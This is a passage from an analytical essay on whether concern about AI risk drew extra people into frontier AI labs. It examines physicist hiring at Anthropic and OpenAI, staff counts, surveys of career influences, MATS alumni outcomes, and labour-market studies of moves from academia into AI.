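Other early Anthropic staff took paths similar to Joseph's move from a safety team to pre-training. Dario Amodei, who said in 2017 that he mainly worked on safety, was leading OpenAI's research when it built GPT-3. McCandlish, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, co-led the scaling study. In each case, the person's skills and research topic were useful for both safety and pre-training.

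Safety researchers can also contribute to capabilities without changing jobs. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that before Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, its most capable model at the time, his team urgently needed an important piece of research done and had nobody free to do it. He asked Ethan Perez, who led some of the company's safety work, and Perez and most of his team worked on it for the next two weeks. Joseph found this reassuring because it meant that the safety team also thought Anthropic had to stay at the frontier. A count of Anthropic's safety staff during those two weeks would have included several people who were helping to finish a more capable model.

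Nanda has remained in safety research at two labs, so a move to capabilities work is not inevitable. But even a modest rate of movement would matter over several years. If 100 people joined safety teams and a tenth of those remaining moved to capabilities work each year, about 41 would have moved after five years. The rate of a tenth is only an illustration, since a few careers are too small a sample to estimate the real one.

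A transfer within a lab doesn't normally enlarge its workforce. If Marta moves from a safety team to pre-training, the lab hires someone for her old job instead of her new one. But a transfer does enlarge the workforce if the lab can easily replace a safety researcher but can't find anyone else able to train models. Marta then fills a post that would have stayed empty, and a new hire takes her old one, so the lab employs one more person than it otherwise would. Amodei said in 2017 that many people were passionate about safety but few were very strong at machine learning, which suggests that OpenAI was in roughly that position. The safety researchers whose transfers add most to the workforce are therefore those with the strongest engineering skills, such as Joseph.

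## Staff counts and company statements about hiring

The career accounts cover fewer than twenty people, while Anthropic and OpenAI together employed roughly 10,000 in 2026. Staff counts give a better idea of how common field switchers were. Nearly all the useful counts describe Anthropic when it was small, and several are figures a founder recalled in an interview.

### Physicists among Anthropic's early staff

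The most careful count is in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, where Andy Jones, an Anthropic engineer, reported the backgrounds of the company's technical staff when there were 24 of them. Twelve had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a doctorate in machine learning, although Anthropic had hired two people who did by the time Jones wrote. Among the 12 without doctorates, computer science graduates were the largest group. The others included graduates in physics, mathematics, engineering and biology, and one person with a GED, an American high school equivalency certificate. At least ten of the 24 had therefore studied physics.

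Jones gives no date for the survey, but Anthropic probably had a technical staff of 24 in 2021 or early 2022. In February 2024, Daniela Amodei recalled that the company had 100 to 150 people when it devised constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles (Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI* (2024)). The paper on that method appeared in December 2022.

According to TMTPost, Daniela Amodei gave a higher share, saying in an unnamed interview that two-thirds of the first 15 or so employees had physics doctorates. That would be about ten people, which is hard to reconcile with Jones's survey. If both figures were exact, Anthropic would have grown from 15 employees to 24 technical staff without a net gain in physics doctorates, while it was seeking out physicists. She may have been rounding up, or counting people with only a first degree in physics. Jones's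 figure deserves more weight because it comes from a survey with a stated denominator. When Amodei described the early staff to an investment firm in January 2026, she mentioned political scientists, ethicists and biologists instead of physicists (Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*).

Counts of the physicists among the seven founders also differ slightly. Midha put the number at four in his September 2023 conversation with Dario Amodei, who didn't correct him. A month earlier, Amodei had named three to Patel: himself, Kaplan and McCandlish. Midha was counting people with "physics backgrounds", which could include a founder who studied physics but never worked as a physicist.

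Many of these early physicists were not new to frontier labs. AI Business reported that eleven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic. If all eleven were among the first 15 employees, only about four of the 15 came from elsewhere. In that case, if Daniela Amodei's figure is right, at least six of the ten physicists had already worked at OpenAI. They had moved into AI before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic did not bring them into the field.

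In August 2023, Dario Amodei told Patel that "there might be 30 or 40" physicists at Anthropic, but he didn't give the total number of staff. Anthropic had up to 150 employees when it devised constitutional AI and about 300 at the start of 2024. The total in August 2023 was probably between those figures, in which case physicists would have made up between 10% and 27% of the staff.

| Date | Physicists | Denominator | Share | Source |
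|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding, 2021 | 4 with physics backgrounds | 7 co-founders | 57% | Amodei and Midha |
| Soon after founding | About 10 with physics doctorates | About 15 employees | 67% | TMTPost |
| Probably 2021 or early 2022 | 9 with physics doctorates | 24 technical staff | 38% | Jones |
| August 2023 | 30 to 40 | Perhaps 150 to 300 employees | 10% to 27% | Patel, with the total estimated |

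The shares in the table don't show a reliable trend, because the definition of a physicist changes from row to row and Jones left out non-technical staff. But the number of physicists clearly rose as Anthropic grew, probably to at least three times the nine in Jones's survey.

### How Anthropic recruited them

According to TMTPost, Anthropic had a scheme that staff called the "Physicist Pipeline", which looked for very bright people who were good at quantitative analysis and at seeing the big picture, then trained them in machine-learning research. Dario Amodei gave Patel a less formal explanation, saying that several founders were physicists and so knew many others they could hire. He also thought physicists picked up machine learning fast. He told Midha that Anthropic had statistics on how its physicists had turned out, but he didn't give any.

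None of this required the recruits to worry about AI risk. Hiring for strong quantitative skills would attract a physicist who was bored with string theory as readily as one who was worried about AI. Anthropic might still have brought a physicist without safety concerns into AI, as it may have done with Yao.

Patel asked Amodei whether he worried about bringing more people into the field, since physicists who might have gone into finance were joining Anthropic and some could later leave to start their own AI companies. Amodei treated this as one of the side effects of deciding to build frontier models. He argued that finance had been the fashionable destination for physicists twenty years earlier and machine learning was now, so Anthropic had not created the interest. "A lot of that would have happened anyway", he said, but some of it would not. He also acknowledged that Anthropic was "bidding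 things up" at the margin.

His answer fits the hiring model fairly well. He admitted that some of the recruits would not otherwise have come, but he didn't estimate how many. That admission is more informative than his claim that most would have come anyway, because he had a motive to think the effect was small.

Anthropic was also advertising for software engineers on a forum for effective altruists. Jones wrote that it wanted "very, very good" engineers with experience in numerical computing and systems that run across many machines, rather than in machine learning in particular. It expected new staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in San Francisco. Jones conceded that this rule lost the company some talent, but thought the benefit to its culture had so far been worth it. Another engineer might have filled a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, though perhaps only if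 they could work in San Francisco.

### What "no prior ML experience" covers

Anthropic told applicants on its careers page in November 2026 that about half its technical staff had no prior experience of machine learning and about half had doctorates. It added that many colleagues never went to college. These figures don't show that half of Anthropic's technical staff switched from physics, philosophy or other fields.

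A programmer who spent ten years building payment systems and then joined Anthropic to keep its computing clusters running would count as having no machine-learning experience. She has changed industry but may be doing much the same work as before. Sorting staff into engineers and researchers doesn't help distinguish her from a physicist either, because Anthropic says its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. All its papers have engineers among their authors.

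The half with no machine-learning experience and the half with doctorates may also be different people. If 50 of 100 technical staff joined with no machine-learning experience and 50 have doctorates, the number in both groups could be anything from zero to 50. It would be zero if every newcomer to machine learning were an engineer without a doctorate, and 50 if all the newcomers had doctorates from other fields.

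The figure also leaves out some field switchers. Kaplan spent years in physics, but he counts as experienced because he had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. A physicist who spent six months learning machine learning at a start-up before applying would also count as experienced.

It isn't clear when Anthropic calculated the proportion. The same page describes the policy, operations and business teams as small, which sounds more like a company of a few hundred people than one of several thousand. If the text dates from when Anthropic was that size, the proportion may have changed since.

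Anthropic also tells applicants that interviewers will ask what motivates them, and that it wants people in non-technical roles to have a genuine interest in its mission. This may select people who care about AI risk, but it also gives other applicants a reason to say they do. Even an honest survey of new staff would be hard to interpret if they had recently explained in several interviews why the mission mattered to them.

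### Residencies for people from other fields

A lab can also recruit outsiders by paying them to learn. OpenAI has run a six-month residency for researchers and engineers who had not specialised in AI, which could lead to a permanent job. Google Brain ran a similar one-year residency, which Cubuk joined from physics. Anthropic's careers page lists no internships, so newcomers there apply for ordinary jobs.

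A residency is more likely than an ordinary vacancy to enlarge the workforce because it can train people who could not yet pass a frontier lab's interview. These people displace nobody while they learn, though they may when they apply for permanent posts. The share of residents who get permanent jobs would therefore overstate the effect. Some would have taught themselves without the residency and joined another lab a year later, as Jiang Xu did when he left physics. Others might finish the residency and take the skills the lab had paid for to a university or a rival.

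### From dozens of staff to thousands

OpenAI had few employees when the first physicists arrived. One of Anthropic's founders recalled joining it in 2016 as one of its first 20 or so employees (Anthropic), and Sutskever put the staff at 55 in July 2017. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). Four people, roughly the number of physicists behind the scaling-law research, would have been 7% of the staff in July 2017 and less than 0.1% in March 2026.

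Anthropic grew even faster. Dario Amodei told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that it had grown from about 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of 2024, and then to 900 or 950 over the next three. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's securities filing, that the company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

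Anthropic kept hiring physicists after August 2023. Amodei told Fridman in late 2024 that it had hired a lot of them "early on and now as well". The 40 physicists it had in August 2023, according to Amodei, would by themselves make up under 1% of its staff in 2026. To keep physicists at even 10% of its employees, Anthropic would have needed 530 of them by September 2026.

The number of physicists at a company can rise while their share of its staff falls. Suppose physicists made up 40 of a company's 300 employees, or 13%, and then 5% of the next 5,000 people hired. The company would have 290 physicists among 5,300 employees, seven times as many as before, but their share would have fallen to 5.5%. Whether safety concerns enlarged the frontier workforce depends on how many people those concerns brought in, so a low share in 2026 would not by itself show that the effect was small.

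These totals also include many non-technical staff. OpenAI planned to hire for sales as well as product development, engineering and research. Amodei told Midha in 2023 that commercial work in particular needs more people as a company grows, because each customer needs someone to look after them.

Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic had hired many senior people, including some from competitors. Hires from other frontier labs raised Anthropic's headcount without necessarily enlarging the frontier workforce. Acquisitions, by contrast, can bring in people from outside those labs. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, an AI security start-up, and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers. If their engineers stayed on, OpenAI would gain technical staff who had not changed fields and whose daily work had perhaps not changed either.

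The filing also gives some evidence on whether extra workers or extra money drove the growth. Anthropic spent 5.9 times as much on personnel in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier. Its headcount grew 5.6-fold over the 21 months from the end of 2024 to September 2026, so it almost certainly grew by no more than that between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The average cost of an employee therefore rose. If the only change had been more people entering the field, pay would have fallen. When employment and pay rise together, employers must be trying to hire more people at any given rate of pay.

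Money for new posts therefore explains much of the rise in headcount in 2025 and 2026, though newcomers may have helped to fill those posts. The rise in pay is less certain, because most of the extra cost came from shares, and their recorded cost can rise with the company's valuation as well as with more generous offers.

### Why a few early staff could count for more

An early employee can affect how many jobs a lab later has to fill. She may build the system that attracts the next investment, choose the next ten recruits or persuade a former colleague to apply. Midha recalled that the company's leaders believed from the start that enough physicists and a few infrastructure engineers in one room could outpace larger, richer teams.

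Suppose that Anthropic would either grow to 5,300 employees or fail, and that hiring the nine physicists in Jones's survey, rather than the people it would have hired instead, raised its chance of growing by five percentage points. The expected gain would be 265 jobs, of which about 130 would be technical if half were. But rival labs would have employed some of the same people. With the elasticities used earlier, even this small change in the company's prospects would add about 44 people to the frontier workforce, or almost five for each physicist.

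The five percentage points are invented, and the true figure could be close to zero. The other 15 technical staff in the survey were also building the company, and some of them may have been harder to replace. Amodei's view that "talent density beats talent mass" doesn't settle the question, since a small team of excellent computer scientists would have the same talent density. He thought this view became truer every month. In late 2024 he told Fridman that Anthropic had slowed its hiring to grow more carefully as it approached a thousand people. Less than two years later it had more than five times that many people. A physicist who joined then might still make an important discovery but had little influence over whether the company would exist.

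## Surveys of what changed people's careers

Staff counts don't show what led people to join a lab. Coefficient Giving, which pays for many of the groups and courses that introduce people to AI risk, has twice surveyed a few hundred people about what shaped their careers. Some training programmes have also tracked where their participants went afterwards.

### The Coefficient Giving surveys

The funder ran its first survey between September and November 2020, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder wanted to learn which recruiting efforts had worked so that it could make better grants.

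People could take part only by invitation. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety research, applied AI and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers they thought especially valuable for the long-term future. As a rough test, an adviser had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied. It offered each of them $200, or a charitable donation, for answering questions that probably took about three hours.

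In its main question about influences, Open Philanthropy asked people to list whatever had increased the good they expected to do, compared with siblings or classmates who had started out in a similar position. They then picked the four most important items. The question was not about why anyone had chosen AI. The 867 answers ranged from medical school to conversations with particular people, and between 45% and 50% had a clear connection to effective altruism or neighbouring communities.

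The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives results for 329 people, including employees of AI labs, staff of AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. The funder asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. 60% named at least one programme or organisation supported by the funder's capacity-building team, which pays for courses, student groups, events and career advice.

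| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The rows overlap because each person could name four influences. They also don't separate the AI risk argument from other influences. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord all wrote about AI risk, but a university group might have given someone that argument, a circle of friends, or an interest in global poverty that led to something else years later.

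The funder's staff warn that the sample may be unrepresentative, because they found respondents ad hoc and partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. This could inflate the results considerably. Suppose 15% of everyone in the field would name a university group, but 35% of the people those organisations put forward would. If the organisations supplied half the sample and the other half was representative of the field, the survey result would be 25%.

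Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have primed them to think of programmes the funder supported. The 2020 survey shows how much prompting can matter. After the open question, Open Philanthropy showed people a list of 34 organisations, works and meeting places and asked how much each had helped them. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when people answered from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. Rose suspected that people shown an organisation's name sometimes answered whether they liked it rather than whether it had helped them. The 2023 figures come from an unprompted question, so they were not affected by a list, but knowing who had sent the survey could still have influenced the answers.

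The 2023 answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, and the great majority of Anthropic's present staff arrived after that. The funder also has the impression that people doing useful AI safety work came through effective altruism much more often before 2023, and that newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly.

### Influence and cause

Even with these biases, the surveys are good evidence that recruiting efforts influenced many people who work on AI risk. If the true figure for university groups were half the published one, one person in eight would still have named a student group when they could also have named parents, partners or teachers.

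But the surveys don't show how many of these people would otherwise have stayed out of AI. The table would look the same whether all or none of the 82 people who named a university group would have reached the same job a year later without it. The published 2023 table also doesn't separate lab employees from other respondents, so we can't tell what share of lab staff named a university group.

The replies from OpenAI's employees in 2020 show how ambiguous a reported influence can be. Open Philanthropy weighted each person's answers by a rough guess at how much good their career would do. OpenAI scored much better with these weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit OpenAI with increasing the good they could do. That answer could have come from someone who had always planned to work in AI and was glad of a job at OpenAI, or from someone who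 would have stayed in physics without OpenAI.

Rose reports that people in the 2020 survey first heard of effective altruism, or something close to it, at an average age of 20. Open Philanthropy found that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Some respondents may have chosen their first field because of AI risk, as Marius Hobbhahn did, rather than switched to AI later.

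Rose describes the 2020 data as mainly success stories, with little about people who set out towards this work and then turned away. Memory may distort even the success stories. Open Philanthropy acknowledged, when discussing respondents' views on the best age to encounter these ideas, that people may remember their younger selves as agreeing with their present beliefs more than they did.

The 2020 questionnaire included a question about whether another event would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been missing. This is a better question than what mattered most, but the answers don't establish whether an employer would have filled the worker's job with someone else.

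### Where the trainees went

MATS, which trains people for AI safety research, surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. By mid-2024, 72 of them (46%) had replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, the research meant to make AI pursue the right goals or to contain it if it doesn't. Another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

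A correction to the MATS report describes that person and two others, who answered later and so are not included in the percentages. Two of the three worked on pre-training at Anthropic, and one of those two also did alignment research. They had trained for safety work and then helped build the models, much as Nick Joseph did. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to make AI safer, which many people would not count as capabilities work.

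About 85 people didn't reply, and if one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the share for the whole group would be about 6%. Newer figures suggest the share could be higher. In advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that 80% of participants who finished before 2025 now worked directly in AI safety or security. Longer-run MATS career data show about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If both figures cover the same people, roughly 10% work on capabilities.

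The 80% includes people on safety teams at frontier labs as well as people at charities, universities and government institutes. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay examined the profiles of more than 600 people from nine programmes, including MATS. He quickly estimated that about 4.5% of them, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The estimate leaves out anyone on those safety teams, so the total at frontier labs may be higher.

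Neither source gives the number of people who switched fields. MATS reported that 40% of its participants had at most a bachelor's degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate, but it did not report the subjects of those degrees. Kidd listed machine learning, computer science, mathematics, physics and neuroscience as suitable research backgrounds when describing an ideal applicant. Clay left the link between academic background and later career to future research.

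MATS tracked people who stayed on for extra research after an early 2024 programme. Most hoped to join a frontier lab, but by December 2024 MATS had found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. A third were doing independent research and 17% had not found employment. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 18 people, so a single hire would have changed them noticeably.

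Hiring seems to have stayed selective. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field. If labs hire everyone who meets a set standard, rather than filling a fixed number of posts, a programme that brings someone up to that standard adds to the labs' staff.

### The missing comparison group

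*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited what 17 training programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, stated that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define the term or give the number of graduates.

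Thomas-Walters argues that a job placement makes the field grow only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. In a survey of MATS participants, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people that keen would have entered the field anyway.

Ryan Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to speed up people's entry into AI safety and doesn't expect all of them to owe their careers to it. But MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a September job advertisement, calls the organization's understanding of its impact "still more qualitative than it should be" and sets counterfactual impact as the standard.

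Thomas-Walters proposes measuring a programme's effect on careers by comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Their scores are so close that chance largely decided who got in, so a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. The programmes already have the scores, and public career profiles would show who was working on AI safety 18 months later. Most programmes are too small to detect an effect alone, so they would need to pool their data.

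This design could show whether a programme changes people's careers, but it could overstate the programme's effect on the size of the field if participants displace other applicants. Suppose Marta gets the last place on a programme and Tom, with almost the same score, just misses it. Both then apply for the only vacancy at a lab, and Marta's training wins her the job. The comparison would suggest that the programme added one safety researcher, although the lab would otherwise have hired Tom.

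Employers would have to supply the rest of the evidence. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to collecting it. 80,000 Hours noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. That makes it more likely that the placements enlarged the field, but these employers may still have had other candidates for the jobs.

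### Changes of cause area

Surveys of effective altruists reach many people who never applied to a programme. In 2020, the movement's general survey had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Cause Prioritization* analysed how respondents to the general survey rated different causes, grouping the ratings into long-term causes, near-term causes and movement building.

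If the same people rated the causes every few years, their answers could show a shift from global poverty towards AI risk. But a change of opinion would be weak evidence of a change of job. Someone can rate AI risk as the most important cause and keep working as a doctor, and Joseph acted on the argument only several years after first hearing it. Such surveys will also miss more newcomers if people increasingly come to AI safety without passing through effective altruism.

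### A survey of everyone a lab hires

A better survey would cover everyone the frontier labs hired in a given year, whatever their job or motive. An independent organisation should question them in their first weeks and keep the answers from their employer, since Anthropic's applicants have already had to explain their motivation in interviews. The survey should begin with an open question about why they came and mention AI risk only afterwards.

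The survey would then ask about their previous field, the other offers they held and what they would have done if this lab had turned them down. It would ask separately what they would have done if they had never encountered the AI risk argument. The offers people actually held should count for more than their guesses about what they would have done. If a physicist turned down Google DeepMind to join Anthropic, Anthropic's offer did not determine whether she entered a frontier lab, though the AI risk argument might have led her to apply to both. The survey should put the same questions to people who refused a lab's offer, because some may have stayed away out of concern about AI.

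Researchers would also have to survey hiring managers. In the discussion below the audit, Thomas-Walters suggested asking managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The researchers could then find out where the runner-up went.

Suppose the survey covers 1,000 new staff, and 90 of them would have stayed out of frontier labs without the AI risk argument. Managers report that without these hires, they would have left 50 of the posts empty and given the other 40 to runners-up. The 50 hires add to the workforce. Of the 40 runners-up, 15 now work outside the frontier labs, so the people hired instead of them add nothing to the total. The other 25 work at another frontier lab, and the people hired instead of them count as additions only if those runners-up filled posts that would otherwise have stayed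 empty. The net addition is therefore between 50 and 75, and following the 25 runners-up further would narrow the range.

The researchers would need the names of the runners-up, in confidence, because several managers might have the same person in mind. If three labs had the same runner-up, only one could have hired that person, and the other two posts might have stayed empty. The survey would also take the existence of OpenAI and Anthropic as given, so it could not count the posts their founders created.

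## Labour-market and publication data on moves into AI

Nobody has run a survey like that, but employment records and databases of scientific papers cover tens of thousands of AI researchers, whatever their motives, and can show when they moved and what sort of employer they joined. If safety-founded labs drew many people into AI, moves should have become more common after OpenAI opened in December 2015 or Anthropic in 2021, and the extra people should have joined those labs. If breakthroughs and pay mattered more, moves should have increased after AlexNet in 2012 or ChatGPT in 2022, including moves to companies that made no appeal to safety.

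### AI researchers in American universities and industry

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked scientific papers to the employment records that American states keep for unemployment insurance to follow the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer except colleges and universities, so it includes hospitals as well as technology companies.

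| | Industry, early 2000s | Industry, 2020–21 | Universities, early 2000s | Universities, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 3,500 | 22,500 | 3,800 | 12,000 |
| Annual pay of the top 1%, in 2015 dollars | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The number of AI researchers at universities tripled as well, so industry did not grow by shrinking the university workforce. Most of the growth came from people who were not already AI researchers, such as new graduates. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, the number in industry rose by about 10,500, and people born in China or India made up about a third of the increase.

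Average pay grew much less than pay at the top. Men in industry earned about $120,000 a year in the first of those periods and $158,000 in the second, while women's pay rose from $88,000 to $113,000. But pay and employment rose together, as they did at Anthropic in 2026, which suggests that employers were competing harder for researchers. Many scientists worried about AI safety could still have entered the field at the same time.

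Top pay in industry began to climb in the early 2010s, around the time of AlexNet. The share of university AI researchers leaving for industry each year then rose from 2.2% to 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, the main change came after 2017, when the share moving each year to large firms at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect this change to the transformer, the neural-network design used in modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Large companies had the data and computing power to exploit it.

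OpenAI opened less than two years before this change, so the timing alone would fit either explanation. The destinations fit the transformer explanation better, because OpenAI was far too young to count among the older firms. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the jump may only reflect its move into the older group. That can't explain all of the jump, since the combined rate for both groups also rose, from 5.2% to 6.4%.

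The flat rate for younger firms could still hide some moves to OpenAI. The median AI researcher at a university was 42, so fewer than half of the 12,000 were under 40. If 5,000 were under 40, five extra moves a year to OpenAI would have raised the rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

These pay figures end before ChatGPT's release. They also leave out unexercised share options and gains on shares, which can be a large part of a frontier lab's offer. An academic quoted in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) said that by June 2025 companies were offering millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. A physicist considering leaving a university that year faced a much larger pay gap than the 2021 averages show.

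### Why career physicists are missing

Akcigit and colleagues count someone as an AI researcher if that person has published more papers in AI than in any other field. Their definition of AI includes machine learning, computer vision, language processing, data science and mathematical optimisation, but no branch of physics.

An established physicist with 40 physics papers who joined a frontier lab and published three AI papers a year would need more than 13 years to qualify as an AI researcher. In practice it would take longer, because people who moved from universities to industry were publishing 64% fewer papers three years later than similar people who moved between universities. A reduction of that size would leave her publishing about one paper a year, at which rate she would need four decades.

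Marta, who has just finished her doctorate and has only a few papers on string theory, could qualify as an AI researcher within a year or two. But the rule applies to her whole record, so she would count as one for her string theory years too. The database would then show an AI researcher leaving a university, with no change of field.

Changing the rule would solve only part of the problem, because the Census Bureau, which controls the employment records, forbids researchers to publish figures about very small groups. A researcher who identified every physicist at OpenAI in 2017, when it had 55 staff, would probably not be allowed to report the number.

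### Computer scientists and the six largest firms

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses a broader sample. It matches people who published papers at computer science conferences with their online career profiles, which gives job histories for about 150,000 people worldwide. A physicist with a single conference paper could be included, but the study doesn't separate people by degree subject.

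The top firms in the study are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic are not included, so the results are a useful guide to what happened at companies not founded on safety. Among people who finished doctorates in 2005, 5% were working at one of the six firms three years later and 26% were in tenure-track university posts, the usual route to a permanent professorship. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 highest-ranked computer science departments.

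Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found a growing net flow of AI researchers from universities to industry, especially from elite institutions to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. They published this in February 2021, when Anthropic was weeks old, so strong researchers were already leaving universities for companies that made no special appeal to safety.

Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether firms were choosing the researchers or the researchers were choosing industry. They used data from a major AI conference that publishes its reviewers' scores, including those for rejected papers. Many papers with middling scores could have been either accepted or rejected. In a 2014 test at another leading conference, a second set of reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the first set had accepted.

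The comparison covered about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. Among those not already at one of the six firms, acceptance raised the chance of moving to one by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. Accepted and rejected authors had similar scores and backgrounds, so a difference in ambition is unlikely to explain the gap. The firms were probably using publications to find talent, as Amodei's team at Baidu did when a member read his code.

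Comparing accepted authors with rejected ones doesn't show that the firms' staff grew as a result, because an accepted author may have taken a job that would otherwise have gone to a rejected one. The proposed comparison of people who just got into a training programme with people who just missed has the same limitation.

### Authors who change subfield

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, directly measured moves between subfields of computer science. They sorted 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 into AI, systems and theory. For each year an author published, they assigned the author to the subfield with most of the author's papers, and counted a move when that subfield changed from one active year to the next.

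The study found 918,862 moves, of which 53.81% ended in AI. Many authors also moved out of AI, but those moves can make up at most 46.19% of the total, so AI's net gain was at least 7.6% of the total, or about 70,000 moves. One author can account for several moves. AI gained more authors than it lost in every year of the study. This inflow was already under way in the 1990s, so it can't have depended on labs that opened in 2015 and 2021.

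The study is less informative about physicists because it includes only computer science papers. A string theorist who publishes her first AI paper appears as a new author, just as a graduate student would. Physicists who work on quantum computing or nonlinear dynamics are a partial exception. The study classes those fields as computer science theory, so these physicists could show up as moving from theory to AI.

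Researchers can also change subject without changing employer, as when a professor starts writing AI papers at the same university. The people most likely to switch subject seem to have been well established. Lu and colleagues call them mid-career and say switching peaks at "age 31.8", but they measure age from a person's first paper, which would put the peak about 32 years into a career. Few of the physicists known to have joined OpenAI or Anthropic had been publishing for close to that long.

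A researcher could use the same database, which covers every field of science, to find people whose earlier papers were in physics. The dates of their first AI papers might show whether the rate of switching rose most after AlexNet, the founding of OpenAI, the transformer, the founding of Anthropic, or the release of ChatGPT. The result would still omit physicists who joined a lab and never published there.

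### Physics career statistics

Three surveys collect data on the careers of people with physics doctorates. The American Institute of Physics asks people who earned physics doctorates in the United States where they work and in what field, about a year after they graduate. The US National Science Foundation asks new doctorate holders in every subject about their plans when they graduate. It also surveys a sample of scientists and engineers with doctorates every few years throughout their careers.

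The surveys of new graduates are taken too early to capture many of the physicists who joined frontier labs. McCandlish and Roberts were postdoctoral researchers before they went into AI, and Kaplan was a professor. A survey a year after graduation would probably have recorded all three as academic physicists. The Science Foundation's repeated survey could record a later move, but its published results group employers by type rather than name, so joining OpenAI would look much like joining any other software company.

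The number of physicists at frontier labs is also very small compared with the profession. American universities award roughly 2,000 physics doctorates a year. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had at most 40 physicists in August 2023. If they had all graduated from those universities over the previous 20 years, they would have made up about 0.1% of the graduates in that period. Physics could therefore have supplied an important share of Anthropic's early researchers without visibly changing these statistics.

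### Physicists at employers that made no safety appeal

Google, Meta, Chinese AI companies, start-ups and trading firms also hire physicists. If physicists joined them at the same times and in similar proportions, safety concerns would be a poor explanation for the moves to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The few moves into AI that can be dated fit technical milestones better than the founding of labs. Amodei entered AI after AlexNet but before OpenAI existed, and AlphaGo drew both Misha Laskin and Jiang Xu into the field. Ekin Dogus Cubuk joined Google Brain in 2018, the year McCandlish joined OpenAI. Physicists were already leaving for finance and data science, as Roberts pointed out, so AI companies could recruit people who were already leaving physics.

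The number of physicists at Anthropic rose at least threefold in about two years, which is the best evidence for the opposite view. But ChatGPT was released during that time and made AI careers more attractive everywhere. Nobody has published a comparable count for Google or Meta, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's increase was unusual.

With such counts, a researcher could estimate how many physicists Anthropic added to the frontier workforce. Suppose physicists rose from 2% to 4% of technical hires at Google and Meta after 2021, and made up 9% of 2,000 technical hires at Anthropic. The rise at Google and Meta would suggest that physicists were moving into AI for general reasons, such as breakthroughs and pay. The 5-point gap between those companies and Anthropic would amount to 100 physicists.

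Not all of those 100 people would have moved into AI because of safety concerns. Anthropic's founders knew many physicists and thought physicists learned machine learning quickly, which could produce the same gap. Some of the 100 might otherwise have gone to Google, and their choice of Anthropic would exaggerate the difference by lowering Google's share as well as raising Anthropic's.

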